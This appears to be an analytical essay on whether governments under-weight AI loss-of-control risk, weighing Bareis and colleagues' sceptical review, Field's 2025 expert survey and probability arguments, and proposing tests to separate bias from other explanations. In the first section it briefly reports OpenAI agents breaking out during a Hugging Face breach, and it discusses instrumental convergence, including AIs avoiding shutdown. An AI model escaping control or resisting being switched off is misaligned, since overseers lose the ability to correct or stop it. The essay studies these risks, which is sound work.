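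Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible outcomes that policymakers should prioritize. They also think governments have given these futures too much attention, not too little. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI in the European Parliament. On this view, officials who spend time on such scenarios have less time for present harms and the power of large technology companies.

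If these critics are right, the research on bias applies to the people warning about AI. Films have made machine takeover easy to imagine, and a detailed story can seem more likely than it is. Frightening forecasts also attract attention and money, so Bareis and colleagues advise readers to ask whether a forecast's author benefits from it.

However, a poor argument for a danger does not show that the danger is small. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases leave out some publications and views, and much technical research on AI appears first in preprints. Their search terms, such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI", favored papers about extreme outcomes. They also ran the search almost two years before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents broke out using existing chips, and their escape can be explained without assuming that they were conscious. The review is therefore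 a stronger challenge to forecasts of extinction than to concern about smaller losses of control.

### Do doubters know the research?

Some people who take the danger seriously think that doubters have not encountered the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this with a survey of people who worked on AI or had studied it at graduate level. Of the 1,090 people emailed, 111 took part and rated how well they knew ideas from machine learning and AI safety. Only 21% said they were at least fairly familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

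Participants who knew less about safety research tended to worry less. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some doubt may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

Knowledge of instrumental convergence had a fairly weak correlation (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. Squaring this gives about 0.05, so differences in knowledge account for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

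A few safety researchers may also have strengthened the pattern. About 23% of participants, or 26 people, knew scalable oversight well, and 15% of them is 4. Suppose that ten of the 26 were safety researchers and that all ten rejected the claim about turning AI off. Then 4 of the other 16 agreed with it:

4/16 = 25%

The gap between people who knew the idea and people who didn't would shrink from 26 percentage points to 16.

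Worry might also lead to knowledge, since someone who fears losing control of AI has a reason to read about it. That knowledge would not by itself be a reason to share the fear, just as astrologers are not more credible than astronomers for knowing more astrology. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a doubter could blame their fears on ignorance too.

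A more reliable result is that 77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% held both views (77 + 43 − 100). An official can therefore agree with critics that the alarm is excessive and still want experts to work on the problem. But people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, which would raise the 77%.

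### What is the right level of concern?

No one can say that officials neglect a danger because of bias without knowing how much concern it deserves. One possible standard is the best available estimate of how likely the danger is, how much harm it would do, and how much a given measure would help. For loss of control over AI, all three are in dispute.

The forum post *Red teaming existential risk from AI* proposes dismissing long-range forecasts that people make with low confidence. It adds that experts have the same cognitive biases as everyone else, so a large number of worried experts is no substitute for evidence. This standard protects governments from having to act on every frightening story. But officials who dismiss a forecast by treating the danger as impossible are making a very confident forecast themselves.

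Suppose an official is 90% sure that the sceptics are right and there is no danger. The official gives the other 10% to the Delphi experts' estimate of about 17% by 2030. The overall chance is:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 1.7%

That probability would score three out of five for likelihood on Britain's risk register. The calculation applies only if the official has some reason to give the forecasters even a 10% chance of being right. But it shows that leaning towards the sceptics is not enough to justify ignoring the danger.

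A second standard, consistency, avoids the dispute about the true risk. When legislators changed their answers because a question described deaths instead of lives saved, researchers could identify a bias without knowing which program was better. Likewise, if two dangers are equally likely, damaging and preventable but officials fund protection against them differently, something other than those facts is influencing the officials. But consistency can't show whether they are spending too little on loss of control or too much on attackers.

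The psychological explanation also has to rule out some outcomes. If the same theory can account for both neglect and panic, observing either one provides little evidence about whether the theory is true.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Start with a 50% chance that the theory is right, and suppose a rival explanation makes neglect and panic equally likely. A flexible version of the theory also gives each a 50% chance, so observing neglect leaves its probability at 50%. A stricter version gives neglect a 90% chance. If neglect then occurs, the probability of the stricter theory rises:

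0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64%

If panic occurs instead, it falls:

0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

Evidence can support only the stricter version of the bias explanation, because only that version could be shown false. Its supporters must say in advance which officials will underreact and when. For example, they might predict that officials who have trouble picturing a loss of control over AI will judge it less likely than colleagues who have read the same evidence.

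### Telling the explanations apart

Several observations would favor one explanation over another. The third column names the rival that each result would support.

| Observation | Result that favors psychological bias | Result that favors a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Officials anonymously estimate both dangers after the same briefing | They put loss of control much lower than the briefing justifies | They estimate both accurately but still do less about loss of control (remedies, agencies or interests) |
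| Officials read either a vivid scenario or a dry summary of the same evidence | The vivid scenario changes how they divide a budget | Both groups divide it the same way (evidence) |
| Agencies have the same evidence as politicians but face no elections | They favor misuse just as strongly | They divide their effort more evenly (elections) |
| A strong test result gets little publicity, while a minor incident gets a lot | Officials respond to the incident | Officials respond to the test (evidence) |
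| Researchers find a reliable way to control advanced AI | Governments are slow to pay for it | Spending rises quickly (remedies) |
| A government makes an agency responsible for loss of control | The agency struggles for money and attention | Its work grows although officials' estimates stay the same (agencies) |
| Two equally effective measures would slow leading developers, one against each danger | Officials accept the one against misuse only | Officials reject both (interests) |

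Field's survey included an early version of the second test. Participants rated nine statements about AI, read one of four texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. One text was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Another was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no clear difference between the texts' effects.

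This counts a little against the power of vivid stories, but the experiment was small. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. If individual changes of opinion typically varied by one point on the five-point scale, the survey could reliably detect a difference between two texts only if their average effects differed by at least about 0.85 points. The texts also made different arguments, so the experiment did not hold the evidence fixed. The participants were AI experts with settled views, and an official who has never thought about the subject might be easier to sway.

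Chinese leaders face no competitive elections and have warned about loss of control, but they also have different information, companies and rivals, so comparing them with elected leaders would not isolate the effect of elections. It would be better to compare ministers with career civil servants in the same government who read the same test results. Researchers would have to exclude staff who joined an AI institute because they already worried about loss of control. If the remaining civil servants prioritized misuse over loss of control as strongly as the ministers did, elections would be an unlikely cause, but differences between the two risks in evidence, available remedies and responsible agencies could still explain the pattern.

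Collecting anonymous estimates from officials would be the easiest first step, since it needs only a briefing and a few hundred willing participants. The briefing should include the sceptics' arguments as well as the Delphi figures, and researchers should ask separately about likelihood, damage and the chance that prevention would work. Officials who thought loss of control was likely but impossible to prevent would need a remedy, and a more frightening scenario would not change their minds.
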